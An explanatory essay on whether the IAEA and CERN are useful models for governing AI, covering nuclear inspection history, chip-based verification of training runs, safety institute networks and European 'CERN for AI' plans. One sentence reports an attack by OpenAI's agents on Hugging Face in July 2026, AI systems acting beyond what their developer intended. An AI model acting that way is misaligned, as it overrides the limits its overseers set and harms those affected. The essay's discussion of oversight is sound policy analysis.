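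At a fuel factory on the same site, about 69 kilograms of material was unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure what was inside. The operator resisted until an outside group publicised the shortfall, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment.

Lyman blames the agency for letting such disputes drag on for years because it was reluctant to treat an unexplained gap as a violation. An AI inspectorate would be tempted to do the same, because a test result can be as ambiguous as a plutonium balance, and an agency that depends on the goodwill of those it inspects has a reason to accept an explanation that avoids conflict.

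### The history behind the model

OpenAI's proposal and the British press reports referred to the International Atomic Energy Agency as it is today. Governments took about half a century to bring the agency to its present form, and their first attempt at international control failed.

That attempt was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, published by CISAC, a Stanford security centre, calls the offer "unprecedented and noble", but the Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. According to Hatz, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and political manoeuvring within the United States also weakened support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

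OpenAI's proposal included a possible limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. Like the Baruch Plan, it could therefore have seemed to rivals an attempt to preserve one country's lead.

President Eisenhower made a more modest offer in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and an international agency would check that they used it peacefully. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. At first it inspected individual items and facilities. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspection of all their nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. One scholar in Hatz's review argues that this treaty became possible because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

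Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors into the facilities it had declared, but pursued a nuclear weapon elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. They had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had few ways to find out whether it was complete. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gives inspectors stronger powers. Countries that accept it have to report more, including their uranium mines, and inspectors can take samples where the government has declared no nuclear material.

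*Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from the American defence think tank CNAS, used the IAEA's history to argue that building a similar institution fast enough for AI was "likely a pipe dream". The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima and took another forty to get its stronger inspection powers, while AI companies now release major new models every few months.

### What made inspection possible

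A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and difficult to produce, and which leave traces. Afina and Lewis think this is the main reason the nuclear model won't transfer to AI. A government can keep a country from building a bomb by denying it the material, but AI is mostly software, and companies design it for mass use.

Governments owned most of the early nuclear industry and closely licensed the rest, so a government that signed an agreement could usually give inspectors access. Private companies develop most frontier AI, and most governments would need new laws to let foreign inspectors in. This makes inspection harder but not impossible. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nuclear agreements also restrict companies and had to protect their commercial secrets.

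After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no government could doubt the danger of nuclear weapons. A country would also struggle to test one in secret, because a network of about 300 monitoring stations can detect the explosion or the particles it releases into the air. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk, and worried that talk of one was drawing attention away from harms already happening to minorities and people in poorer countries. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can do serious things their developer never intended, but it did far less damage than the bombings that persuaded governments to act on nuclear weapons.

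Finally, inspection was part of a bargain. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, ask what AI governance can learn from an agency that both promotes a technology and controls it. Promoting nuclear technology gave poorer countries a reason to join, but the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work they cite, found that countries that received help with civilian nuclear technology became more likely to start weapons programmes.

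"Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review, would adapt this bargain to AI. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs such as advanced chips. The shared benefits would be less attractive than Eisenhower's offer, since anyone can already buy access to good AI models or download free ones. Advanced chips are harder to get, so they are probably the better inducement.

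The bargain also exempts the most powerful countries from compulsory inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and they choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Two of the five, the United States and China, also lead in AI. If an AI agency gave them the same choice, it would miss most of the models it was meant to inspect.

The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, are a better precedent for that problem. Under the stricter ones, each side reported the number, type and location of the weapons covered, and the other side checked with satellites and inspections. Although the two countries had missiles aimed at each other, they did this without an international agency.

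### Copied weights and counted chips

| | Plutonium | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, but only approximately in liquids and powders | Counting means little, because copies cost almost nothing | Yes, one by one |
| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes, though measurement error may hide it | No | Yes |
| What traces does it leave? | Radiation and tiny particles | Computer records, if nobody has altered them | No radiation, but large data centres use a lot of power |
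| Who holds it? | Governments and the companies they license | Developers, and anyone who downloads published weights | Mostly private companies |

A material balance can reveal a theft of plutonium because the plant has less of it afterward, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, since the developer would still have all of them. The copy is also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no inspector can collect all the copies. According to research that Hatz describes, this has no close nuclear parallel.

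Chips are more like plutonium, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Baker therefore studied the narrow problem of how governments could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. One such rule might require a developer to stop training if a model became too good at hacking. The approach builds on work by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit and relies on mechanisms built into the chips that would let inspectors check what the chips had been used for. Inspectors would also look for missing chips, undeclared data centres and signs of tampering.

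Checking chips would be easier than checking plutonium in one respect, because the owner could not hide a violation within measurement error, provided that each chip's record is reliable and the inspector can read it. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of picking at least one of the 1,000.

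A secret data centre would be much harder to catch, as Iraq's secret sites were. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors could not tell by swabbing surfaces for particles that chips had been in a building. They would need purchase records, satellite images, data on electricity use and tips from intelligence agencies, which also help the IAEA. Developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power, so any threshold would have to fall over time and cover more computers. Inspecting training would also not stop people from running a stolen or published model, which takes far fewer chips than training it.

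Baker compares the likely objections to AI inspection with what governments accepted for nuclear weapons. AI companies would fear spies, but nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. On rough calculations, inspecting data centres directly would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Governments have no precedent for inspecting AI, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

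Baker concludes from this that governments should develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing what companies do with them, and set up a limited system soon. It would have gaps at first, but governments could close them quickly once they had the political will. The Iraqi case supports this advice, since the IAEA could tighten its inspections in the 1990s partly because it already had inspectors, laboratories and legal agreements.

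Baker acknowledges some of the argument's limits. It covers verification, but not whether governments would agree on any rules to verify. Governments also gave AI security a low priority in 2023, which made them less likely to accept costly inspections. They managed each of these difficulties in some nuclear agreement, but that doesn't show they could manage all of them at once for a technology that changes so quickly.

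Baker disagrees with Afina and Lewis less than their conclusions suggest. Afina and Lewis doubt that anyone can contain AI software once it is in wide use, and they are probably right. Baker wants to monitor the large computers that produce it, and Afina and Lewis agree that these computers can be expensive and powerful. An inspectorate might therefore slow the development of dangerous new models without being able to recover old ones.

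Other specialists reject the nuclear model more broadly. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that the comparison looks reasonable at first but thinks it fits poorly. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, also worry that it raises expectations and distracts governments from making rules for particular uses of AI. This objection has less force in Britain, where the idea of an AI inspectorate lasted barely a week in public, than it would if officials had spent years negotiating one.

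Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from several other bodies. They suggest a drug regulator's approach to product releases and an international agency inspired by the climate panel. They also favor the International Telecommunication Union, where governments regularly revise radio rules, because AI rules will need frequent revision too.

### A network, a channel and invited evaluators

Governments formed a network of their national AI safety institutes instead of creating an international inspectorate. Ten governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China.

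The network has no treaty, no right to inspect anything and no board that could declare a member in breach. Its members compare their methods and sometimes test the same model together. For an early joint exercise, they used a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so they didn't need a developer's permission. They found that small differences in test setup could change the result. This work is useful, and the IAEA had to do something similar when it set standards for measuring plutonium. But the IAEA takes measurements to check whether states are keeping their commitments, and the network's members have made very few commitments to one another.

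On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the US government announced a direct channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

This resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, more than it does the IAEA. A government can use such a channel to explain an accident before the other government mistakes it for an attack. Neither government has to let anyone inspect a data centre, so each must decide whether to believe what the other says. Several scholars in Hatz's review recommend modest steps of this kind where formal verification is too difficult. Another study in the review, of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, found that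 more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because useful help exposed sensitive information. The same problem could arise if American and Chinese experts explain to each other how they keep an AI agent under control.

AI companies have come closest to inspection through voluntary pledges. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges closely match what he and his colleagues had suggested more than three years earlier, that companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what OpenAI's imagined agency might one day require.

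An evaluator based at an AI company could see much more than METR's team did in six days at OpenAI, and might notice problems before an accident. The IAEA stations inspectors at some large plutonium plants for the same reason. When North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, every other government could tell that something was wrong, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council within two months. But a company that sent its evaluators home would be breaking a promise, not a treaty, and could say it was protecting trade secrets.

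## CERN and the shared research laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a precedent for governments that want to do the research themselves. Inspectors, drug regulators and outside evaluators instead examine what others have built. In 2023 "CERN for AI" was a common name for a public AI laboratory. Newspapers linked it to Sunak's plans that June, but Britain never built one. The idea later won official backing in Brussels, where politicians wanted such a laboratory mainly to help Europe compete.

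### One name for several laboratories

People who used the phrase disagreed about what the laboratory would do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes four possible purposes: lending computers to any large AI project, training frontier models safely, applying AI to public goods such as clean energy, and studying how to understand and control AI systems. Lending computers would require many chips but little secrecy, whereas a laboratory that trained frontier models could hold some of the world's most dangerous software in one place.

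Gary Marcus, who also wanted an FDA for AI, first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind. He argued that some problems were too complex for a single laboratory and not profitable enough for Google or Facebook. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes the call to him alone and discusses it alongside two open letters from researchers who wanted pan-European AI laboratories. Europeans worried at the time that the EU ran large scientific collaborations well but had not done so in AI. By the autumn of 2023, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, Marcus was applying the same argument to safety. He wrote that every large company was making some effort, but that together they still could not make language models stick to facts or resist simple tricks.

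Ian Hogarth's version of the shared laboratory, in his *Financial Times* essay of April 2023, was a secure "island" to which the world would confine the most advanced AI research. Chatham House summarises his argument as being that research would be safer in a controlled, centralised place without the profit motive. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reports that he thought the race towards "God-like" AI could at worst destroy humanity, and that he had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He wrote the essay as a private investor, before his appointment.

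That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out a similar idea in detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block any other training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. The facility would stay off the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The paper did not discuss whether governments would agree to this.

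*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a milder version, an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together leading experts and give them large amounts of computing power. The project would not ban anything, would depend on developers agreeing to share their models, and would not have to belong to governments.

The press reports of June 2023 were vaguer. Information Age quoted the former chancellor Sajid Javid, who liked CERN as a "very controlled environment" and thought its model complemented the IAEA's because "you need a regulator and also ethical research backed by western governments". The Spectator's *The Week* described a research centre in Britain, but the Wilson Center wrote that Sunak would propose a research body "under the auspices of CERN", which suggests CERN would be in charge.

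The Wilson Center's account is hard to believe, partly because it calls the United States an associate member of CERN when it is only an observer. CERN's treaty also limits the organisation to nuclear research and closely related work. Somebody in government probably mentioned CERN to reporters, but nobody publicly described a design.

### How CERN works

Twelve European governments founded CERN by treaty in 1954 to do basic research "beyond the means of individual countries" (Schukraft, 2004, *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*). Each member contributes to the budget roughly in proportion to its national income. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote, so Germany has the same voting power as Bulgaria even though it pays far more.

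The members' money mainly pays for machines. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that smashes particles together. The council approved it in 1994, and it started up in 2008. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build it. The United States had tried to build an even larger collider in Texas by itself, but Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

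CERN's founders restricted its work by treaty. *Towards the European strategy for particle physics* quotes the treaty's description of CERN's mission as nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The treaty also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. In the early 1950s these rules helped West Germany, neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia join the same nuclear laboratory.

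Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an organisation that keeps control of a technology by concentrating it in one place. But CERN does not stop anyone else from building a collider, and it welcomes outsiders. In 2004 about 2,000 physicists from non-member countries used it, roughly a third of all its users. Rivals are rare because colliders are expensive. Hogarth's "island" for AI would need a worldwide ban to keep rivals away, which CERN has never needed. His proposal is usually named after CERN, but it has more in common with nuclear arms control.

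### Who can afford the machine

Blair and Hague hardly mentioned CERN, but their June 2023 report has the best figures for the cost argument. Britain had 1.3% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland. Under existing plans, the whole British state would have about as much computing power by 2026 as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to share it among many kinds of research. Blair and Hague wanted the government to buy ten times as many specialised AI chips as it planned.

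A country in that position might sensibly pool its money with others. But CERN's members did so to build something that did not yet exist, whereas companies already own the machines used for AI.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's budget | About £1.1 billion | A year, around 2023 |
| DeepMind's budget before its merger with Google's other AI laboratory | About £1 billion | A year |
| Britain's AI taskforce | £100 million | Initial sum, 2023 |
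| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million | A year, 2026 |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Planned for 2026 |

The DeepMind figure comes from Blair and Hague, who said most of the money would have gone on salaries and computing. In about 2023, one company laboratory in London cost nearly as much to run as CERN, and a group of European governments could have matched its spending by jointly funding a second laboratory on CERN's scale. Britain alone could have made a start, since its yearly CERN subscription was larger than the taskforce's £100 million.

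Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year. Their total spending would come to about $2 billion a day, more than CERN spends in a year. The comparison is rough, because the companies' data centres also store photographs and run other firms' websites, and only part of the money buys equipment for training new models. But even a tenth of the total would be more than 40 times CERN's annual spending.

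A collider works only as a single machine, but computing power is easy to divide among sites, and researchers can rent it by the hour from another continent. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that scientists would not all have to move to one site, and they allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories. A shared facility makes sense for a laboratory that wants to build frontier models, because training one requires thousands of linked chips. A laboratory that tests or studies these models can manage with much less computing power.

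Chatham House points out that a government can add AI chips and servers in stages, so a shared AI laboratory could open much sooner than a collider. But the equipment ages quickly. CERN has used the same ring since 2008, whereas an AI laboratory would have to keep replacing its chips to stay near the frontier, and its members would have to keep paying for them.

### Publishing dangerous results

CERN can publish everything because nobody can do much harm with a measurement of the Higgs boson. A laboratory that trained frontier models could not safely publish their weights, and it might have to keep much of its safety research secret too. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if its scientists found a way to get the same performance from a smaller and more predictable model, others could use the method to make the largest existing models more powerful. They propose vetting research before sharing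 it, even with member countries.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises the same concern about a joint safety laboratory and recommends limits on membership. Such limits would remove much of what made CERN attractive to governments, which pay partly because all members get the results. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting every country join the ban and share in the benefits while only a few see the most sensitive work. The other countries would then have to trust what those few told them about it.

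The conflict is less serious for a laboratory that only studies safety. It could keep some results back and publish most of its software and methods, as the British institute did with Inspect, its free library for testing models. Blair and Hague thought some tests should stay private so that developers could not train future models on them. Chatham House adds that research into what happens inside a model may not require the newest models.

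CERN's rule against military work would be harder for an AI laboratory to keep. A physicist can study particles without help from a spy agency, but the British AI institute needs people who understand cyberattacks and biological weapons, many of whom work in national security. The same AI model can write software for a hospital or an army. Even if a treaty barred an AI laboratory from weapons projects, its knowledge would still be useful to soldiers, and rival governments would know that.

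Omaar, in *Hodan Omaar statement*, her evidence to a US Senate forum, recalled fears that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and she argued that halting physics research because of such fears would have been a mistake, though she accepted the need for responsible oversight. However, CERN's physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe before they switched it on, because cosmic rays with even more energy have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers can't point to a comparable natural experiment.

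### Competing with companies

Physicists who want to use the most powerful collider have to work with CERN because particle collisions have no commercial market, but AI researchers can join companies that have better computers and pay several times as much. Chatham House worries that a public AI laboratory would fall behind these companies, depend on them for information about their models, and struggle to recruit because it was behind. It also worries that moving safety researchers out of the companies would leave fewer people there to notice problems.

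Marcus's original argument, that companies spend most on research they can sell, is a partial answer. A public laboratory would face less competition if it worked on what they neglect, such as common tests of reliability or tools for auditors. Chatham House thinks a respected international body might be well placed to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns, though, that companies might do less safety research once governments were paying for it. It suggests giving company researchers part-time posts at the laboratory, which would keep them involved but could give their employers influence there.

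### Sentinel and what Britain built

Blair and Hague came closest to proposing a CERN for Britain with Sentinel, a national laboratory that would "loosely resemble a version of CERN for AI". CERN began with a treaty, but the British government would launch Sentinel immediately on its own and let allied countries join later without charging them a premium.

Sentinel would develop ways to examine and contain advanced AI systems, keep Britain's understanding close to the frontier, and look for new kinds of AI that were easier to interpret and control. It was supposed to advance capabilities only if safety improved too. Within five years it would serve as the regulator in an international system that Blair and Hague modelled on the IAEA.

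They set four requirements and warned that the laboratory would probably fail if the government ignored any of them.

| | What Blair and Hague required | The institute Britain built |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Enough to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a guide | £66 million a year by 2026 |
| Freedom | Similar to ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research with its own legislation | Part of a government department, under normal Treasury controls |
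| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a leading AI laboratory | A technology investor as chair and a civil servant as first director |
| Security | Strong enough to prevent leaks and contain dangerous systems | Must protect companies' models, but trains no frontier models of its own |

The institute got far less money and freedom than Blair and Hague had proposed. They had written that it was "better not to fund something at all" than to fund it too little to matter globally. The institute's record counts against that warning, since it gets access to leading models before release on a small fraction of DeepMind's old budget. But its work is also cheaper than the work they described. The UK government first asked it to set up tests for new models before their launch, and did not ask it to invent safer kinds of AI.

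This narrower job also avoids a conflict of interest. Sentinel would have tested companies' models while designing alternatives to them, and it aimed to do a regulator's work as well within five years. Companies might reasonably have hesitated to share their secrets with a laboratory that was trying to improve on their products. Blair and Hague thought research and regulation had to go together because nobody yet knew how to regulate AI without doing research on it.

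They also wanted Sentinel to replace the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which they said had failed to keep the country at the cutting edge. The institute's director, Sir Adrian Smith, called their comments "ill-informed" and said they had not consulted widely, according to Times Higher Education.

### Whether CERN justified public research

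The British institute carries out safety research, funds outside researchers and uses public supercomputers. An advocate of a CERN for AI could call that a modest success, because the government accepted that companies should not be the only ones studying frontier models. There is little public evidence that the government accepted this because of the CERN analogy.

The timing and design are both weak evidence that CERN was the model for the institute. Ministers funded the taskforce in April 2023, before reporters mentioned CERN. On 12 June, the day before Blair and Hague published their plan for Sentinel, Sunak said the £100 million would pay for "cutting edge safety research", according to UKTN (2023). The institute has no treaty, shared machine or foreign members paying a share. When the Lords asked Hogarth about his taskforce's objectives that September, he talked about building up the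 state's expertise and gave the example of fertility treatment, although he had proposed his island only five months earlier.

He may have been realistic, since a chair with £100 million could hire researchers but had no power to close the laboratories of OpenAI and Google. The island could still have been part of the reason ministers chose him, if the essay brought him to their attention, but that would explain very little about why they wanted a taskforce.

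The case for public research doesn't depend on the comparison with CERN. Blair and Hague argued that a government can't regulate what it doesn't understand, and that it needs advice from people who don't work for the companies concerned. CERN proves that governments can share an expensive laboratory for decades, but Britain was not trying to do that in 2023.

### The phrase in Brussels

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the CERN precedent the official endorsement it had lacked in London. She promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", with the stated aim of making Europe a global leader in AI innovation. *CERN for AI*, a proposal published the same year by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents her plan as an answer to Europe's weak competitiveness and argues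 that no single European government or company could afford the investment.

Reddel and Pataki made the economic case for the think tank's plan in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. They wrote that the right laboratory could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros, and that this might be Europe's last chance to catch up. The laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. It would sell some of its work and pay dividends to its members.

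The Centre for Future Generations published a full design, *Building CERN for AI*, in January 2025. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, making its annual budget eight to nine times CERN's. Its members would at first be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada, and their representatives would make the final decisions. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as at ARPA, the American agency founded after Sputnik, and secure in-house teams would do the sensitive work.

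This plan has little in common with CERN beyond pooled money and member governments. CERN does pure research and publishes it, while the new laboratory would work closely with companies, license its technology and keep some of its work secret. Its designers said openly that they had started from ARPA.

The European version still included safety. Reddel and Pataki insisted that the main goal must always be trustworthy AI, and the design includes research on making models reliable and easier to interpret. But the priorities had shifted, and the laboratory was meant to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", while responsible work on the world's most advanced systems could come later. The argument for trust had also become partly commercial, because the Centre for Future Generations expected European hospitals and manufacturers to adopt AI faster if they could rely on it.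 British ministers had made a similar argument for their taskforce in April 2023, before they turned to extreme risks.

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced an EU plan to raise €20 billion, including private money, for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission described the partnership with industry as akin to a CERN for AI. The centres would rent or lend computing power to companies and scientists. This is the least secretive of the four roles people had proposed for a CERN for AI, and it does not require safety research.

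The Commission followed this in November 2025 with a pilot called RAISE, which pools computing power, data and funding for scientists who use AI in their research. It started with €107 million, slightly less than the £100 million Britain first gave its taskforce and about 0.3% of what the think tank had asked for. RAISE is a network with no central laboratory, and its focus on AI for science is closer to Marcus's 2017 idea than to Hogarth's island.

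British ministers have also gone back to talking about national strength. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* in 2026, the technology secretary said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power and that Britain needed "greater sovereign control" over the technology. Hogarth might have used the same figure to argue for an international laboratory, but Kendall used it to explain why the government would back more British AI companies.
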